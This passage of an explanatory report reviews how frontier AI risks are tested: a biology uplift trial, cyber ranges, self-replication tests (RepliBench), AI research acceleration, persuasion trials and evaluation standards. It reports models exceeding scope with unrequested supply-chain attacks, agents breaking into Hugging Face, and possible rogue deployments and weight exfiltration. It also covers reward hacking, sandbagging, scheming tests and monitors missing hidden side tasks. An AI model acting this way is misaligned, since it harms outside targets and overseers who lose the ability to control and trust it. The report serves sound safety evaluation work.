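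Participants had trouble getting good help from the models, which often gave wrong answers about which pieces of DNA to use. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded a picture to the model. Those who used models more did not grow cells more successfully. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

### Why the trial does not prove safety

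The trial gives some evidence against a very large effect, since the pooled estimate makes anything above 2.6 times unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. A headline such as "AI gives novices no significant help" is therefore accurate for this trial but easy to misread. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, and the researchers calculated that this left only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more finishers in the model group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

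The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they could not ask a friend for help or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks. The trial also tested only novices, and someone with a biology degree might ask better questions and spot wrong answers.

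More importantly, the models are out of date. The trial ended in August 2025, the paper appeared in February 2026, and developers have since released several generations of models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks to see how much this might matter. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the model group had chosen the right materials for the DNA task but only 12 of them succeeded, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked.

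The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). The 29 may also have been more able, so the others might not have done as well with a correct plan. Bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger effect, but no one has run one yet.

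The underlying dispute is whether the main barrier to misuse is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up only by doing laboratory work. If it is, improving written advice will not help novices much. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is not a reliable safeguard. The trial partly supports this argument, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, which partly supports the opposing view.

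The trial's clearest lesson is that question scores from that period were a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory. The model group had access to o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists on the VCT, but the group completed the core tasks no more often than the internet group.

No completed laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to be public. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab might produce one. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Whoever runs the next trial should define a worrying result beforehand. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers a starting point. Its forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of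 a human-caused outbreak.

### From hacking puzzles to real flaws

Cyber tests can come much closer to the real activity, because a model can do the work itself. The simplest are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a small test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports that no model could solve its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time.

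The percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard they are, so AISI also measures tasks by how long they take people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long each task would take an expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase per year instead of a threefold one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

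The human baseline is weaker than it looks because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Puzzles also test one skill at a time, in a system where the designers have deliberately left a flaw.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, includes a test called FrontierCyber. The model must reach a goal, such as gaining access to certain data, on current software or hardware with no planted flaw and no set route. It may have to find a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's makers. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

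| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. This is far stronger evidence of cyber-attack capability than a puzzle score, since nobody could have put the answers in its training data. The difficulty labels may be unreliable, because both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that Irregular did not always predict what the models would find difficult. The failure on Elite challenges is informative, but the label is not a reliable measure of how far a model is from being dangerous.

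A flaw is also only part of an attack. In one case GPT-6 Astra took control of a process inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which isolates such a process from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

### Simulated networks

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, to test whether a model can combine separate skills into a complete attack. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring its network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

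AISI records whether each model finishes the attack and how many steps it completes with a given amount of computing. The step count is useful while no model can finish, because it distinguishes a model that gets stuck at the beginning from one that nearly succeeds. A small improvement in reliability on each step can double the number of completed attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a success rate of about 96.3 per cent on each step to finish 3 runs in 10, and about 98.4 per cent to finish 6 in 10.

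An early version of Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, as The Decoder reports, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. The later version also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, the first time any model had done so. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement between versions precisely, but even one completed run shows that the model can do it. A developer who tests an early version and releases a later one may therefore underestimate what the released model can do.

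AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) and found that performance would probably keep improving with more tokens. The published results therefore probably understate what the models can do in this environment.

The test environment favours the attacker. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI notes that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts. A model can try a hundred noisy approaches and lose only time, whereas in the water-company scenario the same behaviour might alert staff within minutes. A completed run therefore shows that a model can take over a small, undefended network once it is inside, but not how well it would do against a company that monitors its network.

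More recent results from Irregular support the same conclusion. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete, multi-stage attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 per cent against 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 scenarios. On shorter tasks, it scored 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. But the two models scored almost the same in evasion, at 52 and 51 per cent, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Evasion is probably the most important skill when defenders are present, so the rapid gains on other tests may overstate progress against well-run networks.

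OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026) sounds more alarming. It says that, with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The two accounts are compatible if "well-protected" means less secure than "fully hardened", but neither term has an obvious cut-off, and many real organisations fit neither description.

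These tests also leave out the people who use the model. A criminal group using a model as an assistant can correct it when it gets stuck, and could do better than the model alone. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for AISI that addresses this. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted hacking challenges, half with AI tools and half without. The trial's design allows a comparison across skill levels, which tests of models alone cannot provide.

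### When models pass every test

A capability test can rule out a danger when a model fails it. If a model cannot solve a simple hacking puzzle, even with good tools and many attempts, it is unlikely to take over a power company's network. Passing the test does not establish the danger, because the real task has further obstacles. Once every new model passes, the test is saturated and can no longer rule out the danger.

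A test stops being informative when harmless models pass it as often as dangerous ones. In an invented example, a developer thinks before testing that there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could give serious help to an attacker. A dangerous model would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and a harmless one 20 per cent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1.5 per cent. If it passes, the chance rises to about 54 per cent. A few years later, harmless models have improved and also pass 95 per cent of the time. A pass then leaves the developer's estimate at 20 per cent.

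Cyber puzzles are now more or less too easy to measure what the strongest models can do. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task they can handle. The limit lets AISI keep comparing models, but a real attacker could use more tokens, so a model that fails within the limit may still be dangerous.

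The Code of Practice allows equal benchmark scores to be used to argue that a new model is no riskier than an old one, but saturation also weakens this argument. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so its successor cannot score higher even if it is much better at hacking. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, where an equal score would still be some evidence that the successor is no better at hacking.

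AISI is making its cyber ranges harder by adding active defences, which is useful because the old ranges didn't test whether a model could attack a defended network. Making the puzzles more difficult is less useful. If the skills needed for the old test are enough for an attacker to cause serious harm, failing the new one doesn't show that a model is safe. Harder tests also tend to have fewer tasks and weaker human baselines, because few people can do them and each attempt takes days.

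Trials with people are harder to saturate because they compare two groups instead of measuring whether a model reaches a fixed score. They can still show how much a model helps even when it answers every test question correctly. But the novice trial took eight weeks to run and another six months to publish, which is longer than the interval between many releases. A developer could run such a trial every year or so to check whether quicker tests still predict real help, but could not run one for each model.

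Expert judgement can fill some of the gap. Virologists or hackers can work with a model for a week and describe where it still fails. A developer could then build a test around the obstacle they identify, as it would around a bottleneck in an attack scenario.

If none of this rules out the danger, the cautious course is to assume that the model has the capability, even without proof that an attacker could succeed. The developer then has to show that people who would misuse the model cannot get its help, rather than that the model is unable to help. Capability scores are not evidence of this, because it depends on who has access to the model and how well its safeguards hold up.

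## Testing for loss of control and harmful manipulation

Limiting who can use a model does little to prevent loss of control, because the harm comes from the model's own actions. For loss of control to happen, the model would have to be able to pursue a project for a long time, avoid detection and keep itself running, and be inclined to do so when nobody asked.

METR used this division when it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies let it read the models' raw reasoning, the working text a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This finding is tentative, and staff might easily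 shut down a minimal deployment, but METR did not rule out either the ability or the motive.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of a model's ability to work alone. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. AISI's measure for cyber tasks also uses human completion time, but with an 80 per cent success rate. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs, since a model may finish a person's four-hour task in twenty minutes.

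METR first estimates how long experts take on each of a large set of software tasks. As Second Thoughts explains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, this puts very different tests on one scale, from single steps that take a few seconds to research problems that occupy an expert for a day. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is:

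chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2 for any k. Fitting finds the h and k that best match the model's successes and failures.

METR's earlier set of tasks gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a k of about 0.58, so the odds of success fall by a third each time a task doubles in length. The model would complete about 60 per cent of tasks that take a person 2 hours 25 minutes, and about 40 per cent of those that take 9 hours 40 minutes. The 80 per cent figure is more useful to an employer who needs reliable work. For loss of control, even a 20 per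 cent chance of success would be worrying, and on this curve the model would have that chance on tasks of about 52 hours, though the curve is unreliable that far out.

The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 12-hour figure is probably the last one worth quoting as a specific number, because in May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

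A shortage of long tasks limits how precisely METR can measure strong models. To find a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that. In January 2026 it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of these take a person 8 hours or longer. As a simplified example, suppose the estimate for a strong model depended on just 10 tasks of 20 hours each, and that its odds of success fell with task length as gradually as those of Opus 4.5. If the model solved 5 of the 10, its horizon would be 20 hours, but if it solved 7, its horizon would be about 85 hours. METR's real estimates are steadier because they use all the tasks, but short tasks that a model nearly always solves add little information about its horizon.

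A few disputed runs can also change the result. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

The time horizon may overstate how useful a model's work is, because programs do most of the scoring. In 2025, METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. The upward trend doesn't seem limited to software, however. An analysis described in METR's *Featured Research* found broadly similar rates of improvement across nine benchmarks in areas including science, mathematics, robotics and self-driving.

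For loss of control, the horizon has been most useful for ruling out danger. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor, both for automating AI research and for "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and escapes control. That judgment is reasonable because a model that fails about half of three-hour tasks is unlikely to run a secret project for weeks. A developer can't make the same argument for a model whose horizon is too long to measure.

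### Skills needed for self-replication

People can stop a model in one data centre by switching off its machines, but stopping it would be much harder if it had copied itself to computers they did not know about. AISI built RepliBench (2025) to test the abilities a model would need to do this: getting money and computing power, copying its weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on another machine, and keeping the copy running.

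RepliBench has 20 groups of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the five models AISI tested, scored above 50 per cent on 15 groups, and on 9 when given only the hardest versions of the tasks. It could rent cloud servers and get past simple security to copy model weights, but it struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies of itself that would last. AISI concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at that time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

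Each model had ten attempts at a task and passed if it succeeded at least once. A model that succeeds in 1 of 15 attempts has about a 50 per cent chance of passing. This scoring makes sense for a task the model can practise in private, but a failed attempt to copy weights may alert staff. If staff noticed one failed attempt in five and then stopped the model, the same model would have only about a 26 per cent chance of ever succeeding. The success rate on a first attempt is therefore worth publishing too.

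A model might also not need all four abilities. Agents inside an AI company already work on its computers, so one could try to run there unnoticed, without renting servers or passing an identity check. A poor score on those tasks is reassuring about escape to the outside world but not about the internal rogue deployments that METR considered.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

If models do much of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive sooner and leave less time for testing. Researchers call the extreme case recursive self-improvement. Luisa Rodriguez describes Anthropic's threshold for this in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* It is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one, as a sustained doubling of the old pace. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything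 that happens in its AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

Anthropic also publishes an automation index that estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so an outside check would be valuable.

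METR provided one, though it studied the speed of progress rather than the index. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them at length. METR's main statistical evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

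METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The automation index and METR's estimate measure different things, so they are compatible. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to finish the other 74 per cent in about two-thirds of the usual time. That is plausible, since staff told METR that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people rather than working fully autonomously.

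METR's findings are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that it had not reached its threshold. METR read both the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Timing accounts for some of the difference. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae reports METR's explanation that its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. One of these finished training only in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

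Whether Anthropic has now crossed the threshold depends partly on what the threshold means. If total progress has to double, METR's best guess is that it has, although its interval extends well below 2. If AI has to cause the doubling by itself, Anthropic may not have crossed it. Taken at face value, METR's 80 per cent implies that Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a separate company analysis of where Anthropic stands against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic could not repeat its August claim now without explaining why METR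 is wrong, although METR's report does not prove that the claim was false when Anthropic made it.

Outsiders can't settle the question themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish explained that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That may be true, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

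The other public evidence is weaker. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these estimates very little weight, with good reason. In a randomised trial in early 2025, it found that software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, even though they believed it made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

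Counting code avoids that problem, but the value of a line of code can change. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this increase means coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Even if he is right, progress could rise by less than researchers' output, because researchers also need computing time to run experiments.

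AECI may exaggerate improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. A developer who watched only AECI could also miss most of a gain in the skill that matters here, doing the work of AI researchers. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a discussion of the August report, that an internal model called Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5 on AECI, about a month's progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent.

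### Deception and cheating

The main difficulty in a propensity test is distinguishing misbehaviour from incompetence. A false statement isn't enough to show deception, because the model might have made a mistake, so testers make sure that it has seen the correct information. For example, they might ask an agent to run 50 checks on a database, break the connection after 30, and see whether the agent reports that 20 checks never ran. If it says in 12 of 100 reports that all 50 checks ran, testers can read its reasoning to see whether it noticed the failure or lost count, although the reasoning may not include everything that affected the answer. They should also run a version in which nothing breaks, to see how often the agent miscounts anyway.

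Developers could unintentionally train a model to pass their own deception tests. Using another company's tests helps address this problem. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests, including tests for scheming, on each other's public models. Scheming is when a model secretly works against what its developers want.

Cheating on a task, or reward hacking, means getting a good score without doing the work. For example, a model that has to make a slow program faster might alter the timer. Testers can catch some of this by running a second set of checks that the model never sees and by reading the records of runs with suspiciously good scores. METR has published MALT, a dataset of reward hacking, sandbagging and similar behaviour, some of which arose naturally and some of which METR prompted. Developers can use such examples to measure how much cheating their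 detectors miss.

Cheating on a test matters for loss of control because the model is pursuing a score at the expense of what people wanted, although altering a timer does not mean it is about to seize control. Cheating also matters because developers increasingly use models for research. If a model cheats when it tests the safety of its successor, the developer may release the successor based on a false result.

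### Acting beyond what people authorised

Scope tests check whether a model stays within the limits of its job. In September 2026, AISI published results from testing a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking requests) switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target gets from someone else. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the job. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

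This is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can seriously exceed its instructions, but the comparison does not show that its tendency to do so is nearly five times as strong. Completing an attack takes skill as well as the tendency to start one, and GPT-6 Astra is a much better hacker. If both models had started an attack in 40 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol had finished 16 per cent of its attacks while GPT-6 Astra finished 73 per cent, the published figures would be the same. A useful report of a scope test gives attempts as well as completed attacks. It also gives the exact instructions, because ignoring a clear limit is a different problem from misunderstanding a vague one.

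Because the classifiers were off, the result describes the model more than the product that customers use, so it is more relevant to internal use, where staff may run models with fewer filters. The simulation does not show whether a model would do the same on a real network, particularly if it had noticed that it was in a test. But similar behaviour has already happened outside a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

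If a model sometimes oversteps, the developer needs to know whether anyone would notice. METR has tested this by giving an agent a second, hidden task alongside its main one and asking another model to review the agent's actions and flag anything suspicious. METR found that detection depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent. Developers should therefore repeat the test whenever they upgrade their agents, because the existing monitor may miss what the new agents do.

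### Persuasion trials

Tests of manipulation usually measure whether a model can change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with several groups of people, including ordinary crowd workers, the best persuaders from a tournament among those workers, and 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

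The researchers gave the debaters several advantages. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other human groups argued the same issues. The debaters also received £30 an hour to research the issues beforehand, for about eight hours on average, and could earn bonuses and prizes for persuading people.

The debaters moved people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points relative to a control group. AI moved them by 4.6 points more (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), or about 13 points in total. In a separate comparison with professional canvassers, AI was nearly three times as effective at getting people to donate real money. The donations are important because they show a change in behaviour, whereas people can report a new opinion in a survey without acting on it.

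The conversations took place in writing, which probably suited AI, because a model can produce a long, fact-filled reply in seconds, while champion debaters train mainly to speak. The trial therefore shows that AI is more persuasive in text chat, and the gap might be smaller face to face. Still, a lot of political argument happens in text, so the setting is fairly realistic.

Persuasion also differs from manipulation as the Code of Practice defines it. A score based on attitude change alone treats someone who changed their mind after reading accurate facts the same as someone who believed a lie, even though the first person's beliefs were not distorted. To measure manipulation, testers would also have to check whether the model's claims were true and whether people kept their new view after learning how the model had persuaded them.

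The effect on one person is also only a small part of estimating harm to a population, which depends on how many people are reached, how long the effect lasts and whether anyone counters it. Suppose an election has 10 million voters and a campaign persuades 1 per cent of them to have a long conversation with its chatbot. If 5 per cent of those 100,000 people change their vote and half of them change back before election day, the campaign gains 2,500 votes. If its opponent runs an equally good chatbot, the net gain may be close to zero. Now suppose 40 per cent of voters already use the same AI assistant every day, and someone secretly slants its answers. At the same rates of persuasion and reversal, 100,000 votes change, and no opponent knows to counter the effect.

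The model is equally persuasive in both cases, but the cases differ in how many people it reaches, whether they trust it, how long the effect lasts and whether anyone argues back. A trial with recruited participants measures few of these factors. A stronger trial result would still be a reason for concern, because it raises the estimated harm whatever the other factors are. But without evidence about reach, a developer can't conclude that a model is dangerous to an election because it is more persuasive than a debate champion.

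The Code also covers the manipulation of people who make high-stakes decisions. Trials are somewhat closer to this case, where persuading one person could be enough. But trial participants are rarely ministers or generals, who have advisers, and a trial about policy opinions does not test whether a model could persuade an engineer to switch off its monitoring.

### Which measures have a danger level

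Of these measures, only the speed of AI research has danger levels that can be compared directly with a number, and companies disagree on them. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of that speed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set its "critical" level at a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By METR's estimate, Anthropic would be at or near its own threshold and far below OpenAI's.

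Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 describes a level of manipulation capability at which a model could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm, but it does not specify what score in a persuasion trial would count as reaching that level. There is also no agreed time horizon, replication score or rate of deception, cheating or overstepping at which developers must stop.

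A developer can still work out a limit for its own use of a model by combining how often the model oversteps with the share of attempts its monitors catch. Suppose it runs 50,000 internal agent jobs a day that could involve a serious overstep, and its monitors catch 99 per cent of attempts. If the model oversteps in 1 job in 1,000, it will make 50 attempts a day, and the monitors will miss about one every two days. If the developer can tolerate only one missed attempt a year, the model can overstep in no more than about 1 job in 180,000, unless the monitors catch a much larger share of attempts.

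## Running a test so that its result can support a decision

Any test result, including the rate at which a model oversteps, depends on both the model and how the testers ran the test. The same model can get a very different score with more tools, more attempts or a different grader. Anyone using the score to decide on a release needs to know whether each of these choices raises or lowers it.

The main danger in capability tests is underestimating the model. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, but it may also fail because the prompt is confusing, a tool is broken or time runs out, and the score is the same in each case. Good elicitation removes these other causes of failure. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation gets low scores, and its staff have little incentive to question them because low scores make release easier. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic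 papers that test AI models, argues that a capability claim describes only a test set-up if it doesn't explain how the model was elicited.

### The model, its safeguards and its tools

Testers should use the version that the developer plans to release, since an earlier one will usually be less capable.

Capability tests also need a version of the model that does not refuse, since refusals lower the score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy of testing a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, at its highest settings and with the best available harness. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it may also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), as users could then do. OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

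Switching the safeguards off in a safeguard test makes the product look more dangerous than it is. Retraining a model to stop refusing can also damage its other skills, so testers should check that the retrained version does as well as the original on harmless tasks.

A poor harness also makes a model look weak. In 2024, METR reviewed about 150 failures by an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and judged that general improvements to its training or harness could plausibly fix about half of them. It then took 10 failed attempts and corrected one fault by hand, the agent's habit of jumping to conclusions. The agent then succeeded in 4 of them.

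The harness also affects a model's propensities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure during a hacking test can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions. A test with a bare harness would therefore overstate how often customers see this behaviour, and a test with the customer harness would understate the risk in internal research.

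### Attempts and computing budget

Testing with too few attempts can also make a model look safe. If a model finds a working attack in 2 per cent of attempts, a test with 10 attempts will miss it about 82 per cent of the time, but a criminal who makes 200 attempts will have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. However, as with RepliBench, counting the best of many attempts can overstate the risk if a failed attempt would alert defenders.

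The best recent evidence on computing budgets comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026). They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than testers normally use, and let the models submit more than one answer.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
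|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, but the pattern is still useful. Software tests already have large budgets, so raising them further adds little, while a small budget on the knowledge and mathematics tests greatly understates ability. HealthBench scores barely changed with a larger budget, so a small budget does not always matter.

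The most important result for cyber risk is that all ten models tested on AISI's hacking puzzles were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds. Newer models also scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks, so a test with a small fixed budget may miss much of the progress from one generation to the next.

Letting models submit repeatedly added 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points when models got no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submission was correct, which is generous to a model that cannot tell which of its answers is right. Testers should match the feedback to the scenario, because a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked, while someone following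 a biological procedure may wait weeks.

A developer can make a test's token budget easier to judge by plotting the success rate against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the end, an attacker with more money would probably succeed more often. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a run of 100 million tokens would cost $500, which most criminal groups could afford.

### Graders and human baselines

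Programs, people or other AI models can grade a test. A grader that rejects unusual but correct solutions makes the model look weaker than it is, and one that accepts cheating makes it look stronger.

Even a small grader error rate matters when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 runs, and the grader catches 90 per cent of real cases but also flags 5 per cent of the runs without misbehaviour. It will flag 9 real cases and about 500 false ones, so the reported rate will be about 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. People should read the flagged runs before anyone publishes a rate. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how many cases the grader missed.

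The human baseline can bias a result in either direction. If the people in the comparison have less time or worse tools than the model, the result overstates the model's ability. If the scenario is about ordinary criminals, a baseline of world-class experts can understate the risk, because a model that falls well short of the experts could still help the criminals a great deal.

Another problem with measures based on how long people take is that they understate a model's ability when testers leave out the people who give up. Suppose ten experts try a task, six finish in an average of 5 hours, and four give up after 10. If testers average only the six who finished, they will credit a model that solves the task with 5 hours of expert work, although a typical expert needs longer.

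### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers many of these choices. It applies to the full assessment that signatories carry out before a model goes on the market, but not to the lighter tests during development.

It requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues explain these terms in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a RAND working paper. A result has internal validity if it is true of the test setting and does not come from a fault in the method. External validity is how well the result predicts what the model will do elsewhere. A result is reproducible if repeating the test with the same data, code and conditions gives consistent results.

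Appendix 3 also requires state-of-the-art elicitation that reduces the risk of sandbagging and matches how customers are likely to use the model. It sets out what the testing team should have:

- Technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. Its examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used test, or three years' work in the field.
- Adequate access to the model, which may include its reasoning and internal activity as well as the version with the fewest safeguards.
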